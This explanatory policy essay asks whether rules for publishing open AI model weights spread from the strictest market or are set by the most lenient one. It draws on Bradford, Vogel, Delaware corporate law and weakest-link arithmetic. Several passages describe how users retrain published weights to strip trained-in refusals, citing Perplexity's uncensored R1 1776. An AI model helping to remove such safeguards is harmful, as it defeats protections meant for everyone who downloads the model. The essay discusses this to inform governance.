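# Brussels effect or race to the bottom in rules for releasing AI model weights

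## Published model weights and the competing predictions about their rules

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns its input into useful output. Anyone who has the finished list can run the model. Several leading companies keep their weights secret and sell access to their models over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

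Governments differ on whether, and on what conditions, a developer may publish model weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) compared the rules of the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no common standard for when a release is acceptable. One company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another judges too dangerous to publish. Because weights published in one country can be downloaded in all the others, it is unclear whose rules will determine what is available worldwide.

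### What a developer does when it publishes weights

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. They fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when each is rounded to four bits, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese news site IT Home. To publish the file, the developer uploads it to a hosting site, usually Hugging Face, and attaches a licence. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers the model under the company's own licence, with a few lines of code to load it.

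Moonshot had opened the same model as a hosted service some days earlier, through the apps and programming interface of its product brand, Kimi. In the announcement, it promised the weights by 4 November 2026. The two forms of access can look identical to someone typing a question, but they differ in whose computer runs the model, and nearly everything that a regulator might care about follows from that difference.

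Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can watch for misuse, filter answers, ban a customer, fix a flaw for all users at once, or switch the model off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these measures depend on controlling access, and that a developer permanently loses them on release. The safeguards trained into the weights remain, chiefly the training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo them with a little more training. The French company Mistral reports that its Large 4 model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, but that figure describes the model as released. Someone who retrains a copy can change the refusal rate, and Mistral has no way of finding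 out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, cites research in which removing harmful examples from the training data resisted later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. The developer has to remove these examples before release, so a rule meant to make open weights safer also has to take effect before release.

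Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model off their sites, which the *Safety Report* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. Nobody knows how many copies exist. Users can run the files on any suitable machine and no central source records this, so *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) had to rely on download counts and similar proxies to measure the worldwide spread of Chinese open-weight models.

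In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The withdrawal was effective because the models were hosted. The same order against Kimi K3.1 Pro, a month after its release, would have affected the page hosting its weights and Moonshot's own service, but every existing copy would have kept running.

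Most developers who publish weights keep back their training data and code, so "open-weight" does not mean "open source". Some also attach licences that restrict what users may do, but these terms can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Nor can everyone run the largest models. Even at 1.4 terabytes, Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for a home computer, so most people who use it will do so through a company with servers, which governments can locate and regulate.

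Published weights also let a hospital or bank run a model without sending data to an outside provider, and no provider can alter or retire the copy it relies on. Amazon (2026) cited customers' wish for this control as a reason for publishing its own model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents an economic model of the trade-off between release policies. In it, open weights carry a one-time cost because they cannot be recalled, while hosted access risks concentrating power in the provider and excluding users who cannot pay or do not qualify. Each of the four policies it compares is best under some assumptions, which may partly explain why governments disagree.

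### Home rules and market rules

Two sorts of government can make rules about a release, and their powers are very unequal.

The developer's home jurisdiction, where it has its staff, offices and bank accounts, can forbid the release of model weights. It can require a licence before the upload and punish people who go ahead without one. If the ban holds, no one in any country can download the weights.

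When a developer is based abroad, a government can only set conditions for its own market. It can fine a developer that does business there, tell local companies not to build on the model, or order a local hosting site to remove it. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, by attaching duties to making a model available in the Union. But a government cannot stop a foreign developer from uploading the weights, and it can do little about copies crossing its border once the weights are online.

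The inequality is smaller for a hosted service, because a foreign regulator can keep demanding changes after launch and the provider can apply them to users in that country alone. With published weights, the regulator's leverage depends on what the developer fears before release, such as losing customers, paying fines or being shut out of the market. The regulator therefore has little leverage over a developer with nothing at stake there.

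The same government can be the home regulator for one developer and a foreign regulator for another. Brussels and Paris could in principle forbid Mistral's next release, while their influence over Moonshot comes from controlling access to their market. The Statement "the EU regulates open-weight models" can therefore refer to either power.

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's model are all hosted on Hugging Face, an American company, which gives the US government some control over the distribution of Chinese and French models as well as American ones. This control is weaker than a ban by the developer's own government, because Moonshot, which develops Kimi, could offer the weights from a server in China the next day.

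How far the home governments could go in practice is unsettled. In the United States, Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on open weights, but only at the right chokepoints, because the developer loses control once the weights are public. The Constitution may also limit the government. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing regime to include free-speech protections regardless. The US government has not published the framework under which it now vets new models, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

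On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The draft would prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft treats the transfer of technology differently from access to a service, which is roughly the difference between downloading a model and using a hosted one.

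### Three predictions

One prediction is that developers will follow the rules of the strictest large market worldwide. A developer that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and because a published file is the same everywhere, it will not make a laxer version for the rest of the world. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect and set out the conditions for it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied the idea to AI while the EU was still writing its AI Act.

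The opposite prediction is a race to the bottom, because the most lenient jurisdiction determines whether weights are released. Once one country allows a release, people everywhere can get the weights, including in countries that would have forbidden the release. The strict countries then bear the burden of their rules without getting the protection, and may lower their standards to keep their own developers competitive.

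A third prediction is that rules will differ by territory. Each large jurisdiction would keep its own rules, and developers would offer a model in some places and withhold it in others, for instance through a licence that grants no rights to users in Europe.

Suppose the EU required a costly safety test that Moonshot would rather skip. If the strictest market prevails, Moonshot runs the test and everyone downloads a tested model. If the most lenient jurisdiction prevails, Moonshot publishes the untested model from China and everyone, including Europeans, downloads it. If rules differ between markets, Moonshot publishes the untested model with a license clause that excludes Europe. European companies with legal departments avoid it, but a hobbyist in Lyon downloads it anyway. In the last two cases, the same file is on the same hosting site, and the only difference is who is willing to use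 it openly.

The second prediction also combines two separate claims. One is that governments will loosen their laws in a race to the bottom. The other is that one permissive country supplies everyone, which can happen without any government changing its laws. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least protective participant determines how much protection all the others get. A dozen countries could keep strict laws without affecting what people can download.

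### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

These rules matter largely because open-weight models are not years behind closed ones. Companies in three jurisdictions published weights for competitive models within five weeks in the autumn of 2026. Mistral released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model trained on European infrastructure, on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon with Ergo on 1 December. China, the EU and the United States could therefore each forbid releases by at least one developer based there.

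*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measure of the gap between open and closed models. It takes an open model's score on an index of many tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open model, 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

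A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. The measure also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the true lag is probably longer. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag for the first months of 2026 at four months, which is in the same range.

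The lag looks longer for hacking ability, which worries governments most at present. In July 2026 AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, dated 16 October, that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. That estimate rests on different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again, and it predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI warned that its own result did not indicate whether open models would match the jump that the best closed models made in April 2026.

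A single score also can't show how much the gap between open and closed models varies by task. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model on one public coding test, with 77.9 against 75.2 for Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's internal set of very long tasks, it scores 13.1 against 72.6. Selected results from the same table could therefore be used to argue either that open models have caught up or that they are hopelessly behind.

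The gap between the leading open models may matter more to whose rules count than the gap between open and closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo by Raschka's measure. If the US had forbidden Ergo's release, Kimi would still have been the best model available for download. If China had kept all Chinese weights at home, the best would probably have been Ergo, which beats Mistral Large 4 on all but one of the twelve tests in Amazon's table, and people who download models would have been set back about three months. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites the Chinese lead to argue that an American ban would be a mistake, because it would leave open-weight models to China without making anyone safer. This argument depends on China keeping its lead and continuing to allow the releases.

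## The view that the strictest large market sets the rule

The idea that one strict market can set the standard for everyone else comes from the history of American car emission rules. Federal law allows California, alone among the states, to set its own limits for new cars, and lets other states adopt California's limits instead of the national ones. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to roughly the level California already had. The political scientist David Vogel used this history in *Trading Up* (1995) to argue against the common fear that freer trade would push every country towards the weakest protection. Vogel called the upward movement of standards the California effect.

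*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how a strict market can raise standards elsewhere. A manufacturer that wants customers in a rich, strict market has to build products to that market's standard. Once it has paid for the change, it gains if its own government adopts the same standard, because it can make more of its products alike and its rivals at home have to catch up. Canada tightened its car emission limits step by step in response to California and Washington. Within Europe, strict standards in Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark made it hard for firms from other member states to sell there, and the EU then settled on common product rules close to the strict ones. In that case, market pressure raised the standard only through EU legislation.

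Vogel accepted that the effect works much less well for rules about how a product is made than for rules about the product itself, a limit that matters a good deal for AI. Steel from a dirty furnace is the same as steel from a clean one, so foreign customers give the steelmaker no reason to clean the furnace. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) looked for California's influence on all pollution-control spending by American states between 1977 and 1994 in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* and found a minor role at best. That spending covers far more than cars, so the result fits Vogel's limit.

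The limit has exceptions. Europe's threat to ban furs from animals caught in leg traps led Canada and, to a lesser extent, the United States to make inexpensive changes to their trapping rules. But when Europe banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States kept using the hormones and lost an important export market.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, extended the argument from one American state to the EU, and developed it further in a 2020 book of the same name. Earlier writers had explained this influence mainly by market size. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014), a shorter version of the article, argues that market size is only one of five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction must meet.

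A market's influence on a firm depends on how much the firm sells there compared with elsewhere. An EU directive on scrapped cars, for example, regulates their recyclable parts and toxic metals. Korean and Japanese carmakers, which had a strong presence in Europe, adjusted to it, while American carmakers, which sold virtually no cars there, barely reacted.

Regulatory capacity is the ability to write workable rules and to punish firms that break them. The European Commission could make Microsoft and Intel change how they sold software and processors because it had the staff to investigate them and the power to impose record fines. Firms could ignore the same rule in a market of the same size that had no such institution. Bradford expected a lack of regulatory capacity to keep the fast-growing Asian economies from setting global rules for some time.

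The jurisdiction must also want strict rules. The United States led the world in consumer and environmental protection until the 1980s. Europe then overtook it, partly because European regulators will act on reasonable grounds for concern, while American regulators must first quantify the risk. One result, according to Bradford, is that McDonald's no longer puts soft-plastic toys in American Happy Meals. A government that dislikes a European rule can displace it only by adopting a stricter one, which it does not want to do.

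The strictest large market doesn't always set the rule. China's rules on online speech are stricter than Europe's, but Western platforms have not adopted them worldwide. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her book, Bradford (2021) attributed this to legitimacy. She said technology companies want the public to associate them with European values, not with Chinese censorship.

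The fourth condition is that the target of the rule is what economists call inelastic, meaning it cannot easily move away. A family in Milan buys its groceries in Milan, so a food company has to meet European safety rules to sell to them. By contrast, a shipowner can register a ship under another country's flag, and traders can move their business to another financial centre if the EU taxes their transactions.

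A European rule spreads beyond Europe when a firm finds it impractical or unprofitable to make one product for Europe and another for everyone else, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility. In 2022 the EU required new phones sold there to charge through a USB-C port by the end of 2024. Apple, which had used its own Lightning port on iPhones for a decade, switched in every country with the iPhone 15 in September 2023. Continuing to make Lightning phones for Americans would have meant two designs and two sets of parts to preserve a feature that few customers would pay to keep. Apple had already moved its laptops and most of its tablets to USB-C, so the EU may have hastened the change more than caused it.

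Legal and practical obstacles, as well as the cost of a second production line, can keep businesses from following different rules in different markets. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell after the American authorities had cleared it. Both companies were American, but they could not practically merge everywhere except in Europe. American farmers had trouble keeping genetically modified crops separate from other crops between field and ship, so some planted only varieties the EU had approved.

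Film distributors, by contrast, could use region codes to sell different DVDs in different parts of the world. Bradford also considers cars divisible, even though they gave the California effect its name, because manufacturers now fit different technology for different emission rules. Companies have a reason to look for such solutions, so a product that is indivisible today may later become divisible.

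### How companies carry the rule into law

The voluntary changes firms make outside Europe, described so far, are the de facto effect. They can lead to the de jure effect, in which other governments write the European rule into their own law. Suppose an American toymaker has reformulated its plastics for Europe and now sells the new toys at home as well. It bears a cost that a purely domestic rival avoids. If Congress adopts the European rule, the rival bears that cost too, so the toymaker has a reason to lobby for a law it might once have opposed.

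Companies that already comply with a strict rule will often find allies in environmental groups. The companies want the rule because their competitors don't comply with it, and the environmental groups want it because they believe in it. Vogel and Kagan call this a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers, after the preachers who wanted bans on alcohol and the smugglers who profited from them. The companies' compliance also makes it harder to use the usual argument against regulation, that a standard is unworkable, because products on sale already meet it.

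There is less evidence for the lobbying route than its logic would suggest. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, found that this route was common for American and Californian rules but had been demonstrated for only one European regulation, a scheme for auditing companies' environmental management. Some large technology companies have called for an American equivalent of the GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy law, but Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure how successful this lobbying would be.

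Governments also copy European law for reasons that have little to do with exporters. Bradford pointed out that EU rules are detailed and available in many languages, so a country with few specialist lawyers can save a lot of drafting by borrowing them. China has used European rules on chemicals, hazardous substances and personal data as models. A foreign law that resembles a European one is therefore weak evidence that any company asked for it.

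### When one version beats two

Bradford's conditions can be reduced to two decisions. The firm decides whether to stay in the strict market and, if it stays, whether to sell the strict version everywhere or keep a laxer one for other countries.

A firm earns 100 in the strict market and 300 in the rest of the world. Complying with the strict rule costs 20. Customers elsewhere like the strict version slightly less, so selling it to them reduces revenue there by 5%, or 15. Keeping a second, laxer version for those customers costs 30.

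| | One strict version for all | Two versions | Leave the strict market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as above | 100 + 285 − 20 = **365** | 100 + 300 − 20 − 30 = 350 | 300 |
| Second version costs only 5 | 100 + 285 − 20 = 365 | 100 + 300 − 20 − 5 = **375** | 300 |
| Strict market brings in only 10 | 10 + 285 − 20 = 275 | 10 + 300 − 20 − 30 = 260 | **300** |

With the original figures, the firm sells the strict version to everyone, so the rule spreads to countries that never adopted it. If a second version costs only 5, the firm earns more by selling both versions, and the rule affects only what it sells in the strict market. If the strict market brings in only 10, the firm earns most by leaving that market, and the rule no longer affects anything it sells.

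The firm pays the compliance cost of 20 whether it makes one version or two, so that cost doesn't affect the choice between them. The choice depends only on whether the revenue lost elsewhere (15) is smaller than the cost of a second version (30). The compliance cost does affect whether the firm leaves the strict market. With the original costs, the firm stays as long as that market brings in more than 35, which covers compliance and the revenue lost elsewhere.

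A regulator might therefore have mixed feelings about divisibility, because a cheap second version helps the strict market keep its suppliers but deprives other countries of the safer product. If the second version costs 5, the firm stays in the strict market if its revenue there exceeds 25, instead of 35.

Real compliance costs are also more complicated than a single payment of 20. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish costs that a firm pays once, such as redesigning a product, from those that grow with the number of customers. Content moderation on social media is an example of the second kind. One estimate put the number of Facebook's moderators at between 15,000 and 35,000, and a platform that applied a strict moderation rule worldwide would need many more. A rule is much more likely to spread to other markets if firms have to pay only once to comply with it.

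### What the theory predicted for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the AI Act as the Commission proposed it in April 2021. They thought market conditions were fairly favourable to a Brussels effect, because the EU accounted for between 5 and 20% of world spending on AI and a few multinational firms dominated the industry. But their predictions varied widely by type of system, largely because of differences in "early forking", their term for how far back in development a firm would have to go to make a separate version.

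Tesla has split its product by market at a late stage. When Europe revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A notice telling people that they are talking to a chatbot is just as easy to switch on for one country, so a rule requiring it would have little effect elsewhere unless customers everywhere came to expect it. A rule about training data affects a much earlier stage of development. The developer might have to gather new data, retrain the system and then maintain two systems.

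They were most confident that European rules would spread for products that European safety law already covered, such as medical devices. A manufacturer usually sells one device worldwide, and changing it can mean repeating expensive studies of its safety and effectiveness. They thought rules could plausibly spread for systems that hire workers or assign them tasks, and were somewhat less certain about legal software and remote biometric identification. They did not expect much effect on credit scoring, policing or power grids, where governments or regional firms predominate. They also expected outright bans to spread only rarely, because a company can obey a European ban by not selling the product in Europe.

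The forecast for foundation models, the large general models that other companies use to build products, was "likely for some". It depended on whether the final Act would cover such models, how large the market for high-risk uses would become, and whether compliance would require changes to the original training. The first question is now settled, because the Act does cover general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) describes the Act as binding any provider in the world whose models reach users in the EU.

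Other parts of the forecast remain untested. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the rules for high-risk systems to have the strongest effect, but the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. They also thought European rules would have little direct effect on Chinese developers, because most stayed at home or, like TikTok's owner ByteDance, already ran separate products for China and abroad. That assumption is less sound now that Moonshot publishes the same weights for Chinese and European users.

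Bradford's later work treats AI as part of a wider contest over technology. *Digital Empires* (2023) describes a market-driven American model, a state-driven Chinese one and a rights-driven European one, and argues that the American model is losing ground. A later article, *The False Choice between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, attributes Europe's shortage of large technology companies to causes such as fragmented markets and scarce investment capital rather than to strict rules. This matters to the theory because the Brussels effect requires a regulator that wants to stay strict, and a government that blames its own rules for driving developers away may not want to. Bradford wrote in 2014 that any limits on the EU's regulatory power would probably come from inside the EU.

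### One training run, one file

In some respects, Vogel and Bradford's theory fits open weights better than hosted AI, although neither had in mind a product that its maker gives away as a file.

The provider of a hosted model can vary its filters and warnings by country, much as Tesla did with Autopilot, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected that checking a customer's location would usually be cheap. An open-weight developer cannot make such adjustments after uploading the weights. To comply with a rule that requires a safer open model, the developer therefore has to release a different file, and cannot turn off the changes for users in Texas.

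Filtering the training data is the earliest point at which two versions of a model can diverge. Suppose a rule led a developer to remove detailed material on making pathogens before training began. The developer would then have to pay for a second training run, or at least substantial further training, to offer an unfiltered model elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung cited an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, at a time when the computation behind such models was doubling about every six months. In the terms of the worked example, the second version would be very expensive, while the filtered one might lose only a few customers.

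Compliance also costs no more when more people download the file. A developer that has filtered its data and tested its model doesn't have to repeat that work if ten million people download the weights instead of a thousand, whereas Facebook would need more moderators for more users. The same is true of documentation. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that documentation rules were reasonably likely to spread, because a company can give everyone the description of its system that it wrote for Europe, and few customers will object.

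European companies that build on open models also put some pressure on developers to disclose how the models were trained. A business that turns an open model into a hiring tool may have to document the model's training, which only the original developer can explain. The business therefore has a reason to choose a model that comes with this information, and a customer in Brazil who downloads the same model gets it too.

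Together, these points make a strong case that a developer complying with one large market's rule will release the same safer weights everywhere, including in countries with no rule. Developers can filter training data, as Moonshot did when it removed material on cyberattacks from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Chinese rules provide an example of one country's restrictions reaching users elsewhere. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Even on computers outside China, the model avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or repeated the official line on them. DeepSeek had made only one version of the weights, so copies used abroad also reflected the preferences of its strict home regulator. The example shows that a rule can spread through released weights, but it doesn't show that a foreign market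 could have imposed the rule, because the Chinese regulator had direct power over DeepSeek.

The argument is weaker for duties that don't change the weights, such as guarding the developer's premises or reporting accidents. In this respect they resemble the rule about the steel furnace. The EU can still make such duties a condition of access to its market, as it did with trapping and fur. But a person who downloads the model in a country without those rules benefits much less from them than from filtered training data.

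### Retraining by users

One objection is that users can retrain a published model, as happened with DeepSeek's R1. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions on censored subjects. Only Perplexity had to do the retraining, because anyone could then download the result. So even if a safeguard reached every country with the original model, it might not last in any of them.

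How much retraining weakens the argument depends on when in training the developer adds the safeguard. If the safeguard consists of refusals trained in at the end, users can often remove them cheaply, but the developer can just as cheaply make a version without them. The second version then costs something like 5 instead of 30, and the theory predicts that the developer will split its product even if users can't retrain the model. Retraining therefore does little further harm to the prediction that the strictest market sets the rule, which was already weak in this case.

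If the developer filters dangerous material out of the data before training, the model never learns it, and anyone who wants to restore it has to find the material and teach it to the model. A second version is expensive for the developer for much the same reason. The safeguards most likely to spread worldwide are therefore also the hardest for users to remove, which is the theory's best reply to the objection.

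Filtering the training data is only a partial reply. The developer still has the material it filtered out, and could train the finished model on it for less than it would cost to start again. A well-funded group could do the same with its own material. The tenfold gain in resistance that the *International AI Safety Report* cites may stop a hobbyist but not an intelligence agency, and governments worry more about well-funded groups than about casual users.

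Retraining matters less when a rule has other purposes. Most people who use an open model will never retrain it, and many will reach it through a company that runs the published version on its own servers. Hardly anyone would retrain a model to make it less accurate or bother to remove its documentation. If a rule is meant to improve the ordinary product, the strict version can achieve much of that even though some people alter their copies.

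The argument so far depends on the developer wanting to stay in the strict market. The firm in the example left when that market brought in only 10, and a developer that gives its model away may earn even less than that from Europeans. It would also lose less by leaving than Apple would, because Europeans could still download the weights from a server in another country, whereas they have to buy an iPhone from somebody.

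## The view that the most lenient jurisdiction sets the rule

A lenient country can undermine stricter ones by attracting their developers, by pushing their governments to lower standards, or by letting its own developers publish model weights. Warnings about a race to the bottom often don't distinguish between these.

Suppose France banned the release of powerful open-weight models. Mistral might move to a country without a ban and keep serving French users from there, which would be regulatory arbitrage. The French government might anticipate this and drop the ban, and its neighbours might relax their own rules to keep up, which would be a race to the bottom. Or Mistral might stay and obey, France might keep the ban, and people in France would download a Chinese model instead. The ban would then fail because of the weakest-link problem, even though no firm had moved and no country had relaxed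 its rules.

Arbitrage can be seen in where companies keep their staff and computers, while a race to the bottom would appear as governments loosening their laws. If governments were tightening their laws instead, that would count against a race to the bottom, but one permissive country could still supply model weights to the rest.

### Delaware and the race to the bottom

The idea of a race to the bottom owes much to a dispute about American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are. It pays that state a fee, and courts apply the state's law to relations between the company's managers and shareholders. Most large American companies have chosen Delaware, a very small state, and their fees supplied an average of 17% of its tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, according to *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014).

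William Cary, a former head of the US stock market regulator, argued in 1974 that managers choose the state where a company incorporates, so a state that wants incorporation fees has to please managers at the shareholders' expense. He called the result a "race for the bottom". Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would notice if a state's law was bad for shareholders. A company under such a law would pay more to raise money, its share price would fall, and its managers would risk bankruptcy or a takeover. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore pick a law that investors liked, and competition between states would improve the law for shareholders.

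Romano agrees with Winter and treats company law as a product that states sell. Few states try to lure companies away from Delaware, but many revise their laws to keep the ones they have, which Romano calls defensive competition. Other scholars doubt that states compete much. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, which can take over any question it considers important. No world authority could take over questions of AI regulation from national governments in this way.

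Romano's defence of competition relies on the costs and benefits of company law falling almost entirely on the managers and shareholders of the company concerned. The effects of open weights spread much more widely. Where a state can pass the costs on to outsiders, Romano expects it to allow too much. A country that permits the release of a dangerous model bears only part of the harm, because criminals anywhere can use it. But it also gets only part of the benefit, because hospitals abroad can use the model for free. It therefore has a reason to ignore most of the consequences, good and bad, and could permit too few releases as well as too many.

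Richard Revesz made a similar defence of competition over environmental standards in 1992. He argued that a state weighing jobs against the pollution of its own air has good reason to strike the balance its residents want, and that a national minimum wouldn't end the competition, because states could compete through taxes or workplace safety instead. Revesz treated pollution that crosses borders as a separate problem, and the harm from a published model is much more like that kind of pollution than the local kind. Even for local pollution, *Environmental Regulatory Competition*, a review of the evidence, finds that competition is efficient only under a long list of conditions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

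The predicted race to the bottom has also been hard to find. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) examined the environmental policies of 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top. This may be because, as Holzinger and Knill (2004) suggest, governments facing this sort of competition also cooperate, agreeing on common standards before they undercut each other. This explanation is less reassuring for AI, where the largest powers have agreed on very little.

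Competition may also keep governments from raising standards, even when it doesn't lead them to lower any. In *Balancing Positive and Negative Integration*, the political scientist Scharpf (1997) described competition between European countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by undercutting the others and all end up with less protection than any of them wanted. But Scharpf wrote that even without a downward race, lost competitiveness had become an almost unbeatable "killer argument" against stricter environmental rules for industry.

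The same argument is common in AI policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America should beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". A count of repealed laws would understate the effect of competition because it would miss rules that such arguments kept from being passed.

### Product rules and process rules

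Scharpf's killer argument applies to rules about how firms make things, the kind that Vogel thought a strict market was less able to spread. It has less force against rules about the products themselves, because governments can apply these to imports. A country that bans a toxic paint can also block imports of it, so its own paintmakers don't lose domestic sales to rivals from countries with laxer rules.

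Murphy (2005), in *Interjurisdictional Competition and Regulatory Advantage*, predicts that competition tends to make rules on production laxer and rules on market access stricter. Murphy adds that the direction depends on how easily firms can move their assets. Where assets are easy to move, as in offshore banking, governments compete by offering lax rules. A firm with expensive assets tied up in many countries prefers those countries to have similar rules.

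A rule on releasing weights can regulate either the product or how it is made. If a government requires that a model be unable to help make a pathogen, it can test the finished file, as it would test paint. Requiring the developer to guard its premises or consult outside experts before release regulates production instead. Judged by their content, many of the rules that governments care about most are product rules, which should become stricter according to the theory.

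The theory's prediction depends on an importing country being able to refuse entry, but a country can't reliably keep out a free download. A product rule on weights is therefore about as hard to enforce as a process rule when the developer is foreign and has no business in the country. Murphy's reasoning would suggest strict standards for models that companies openly use or sell, and lax ones for models that individuals can get.

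Murphy also expects powerful firms to push for rules that suit them, which may be strict ones. A company that sells access to a hosted model would gain from a law that stopped its rivals from releasing their model weights for free. Its lobbying could therefore lead a government to restrict open weights, even while the company resists regulation of its own services.

### The arithmetic of one permission

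The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explained the weakest-link problem with an imaginary low-lying island. Each islander builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so its height determines how well the whole island is protected, however high the others are.

Hirshleifer contrasted this with a "best-shot" good, where everyone gets the largest amount that anyone provides. For instance, if one laboratory finds a cure, it doesn't matter that the others failed. Open weights fit both descriptions, because protection from a dangerous model and access to a useful one both depend on the most permissive country. Someone who thinks open models do far more good than harm can accept this section's account of how releases spread and welcome the spread.

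Suppose that developers in five jurisdictions could each publish a model with a dangerous ability, and that each government has a 20% chance of permitting it. If the governments decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%. That leaves about a 67% chance that at least one permits the release and the model comes out, even though each government is 80% likely to refuse.

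| Jurisdictions that could permit the release | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

One government acting alone can't lower the chance of a release much. If one of the five bans such releases outright, the chance that at least one government permits a release falls from 67% to 59%. To bring it back down to 20%, each of the five would have to reduce its own chance of permitting a release to about 4.4%.

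The assumption that governments decide independently matters a great deal. They read the same test results and borrow from each other's laws, so their decisions will often agree. If all five always made the same decision, the chance of a release would be 20%, the same as with a single government. If they decided together half the time and independently the other half, it would be about 44%.

Rivalry makes it more likely that at least one government will permit a release, because a government may choose to supply what others have refused to. If exactly one of the five always did this, and each was equally likely to be the one, every government would still have only a 20% chance of permitting a given release, but the model would always be released. It is therefore more useful to know whether the United States and China tend to draw the same conclusions from the same evidence or to take advantage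 of each other's refusals than to have a precise estimate of how strict either of them is.

The problem remains even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who can each take a step that affects everybody. Each wants to take it only if it would do good overall, but has to estimate its value with some random error. Because one agent is enough to take the step, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

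If F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d, an agent will approve a harmful step of true value V with probability p = 1 − F(−V). At least one of N agents will approve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as before. If the step's true value is −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of five does so about 58%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

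Agents who know about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it by requiring a margin of safety before they act. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if its estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. Agents could also hold a vote or defer to the law. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that where no international law exists, deferring to national laws recreates the problem between countries, because the country with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to allow the action.

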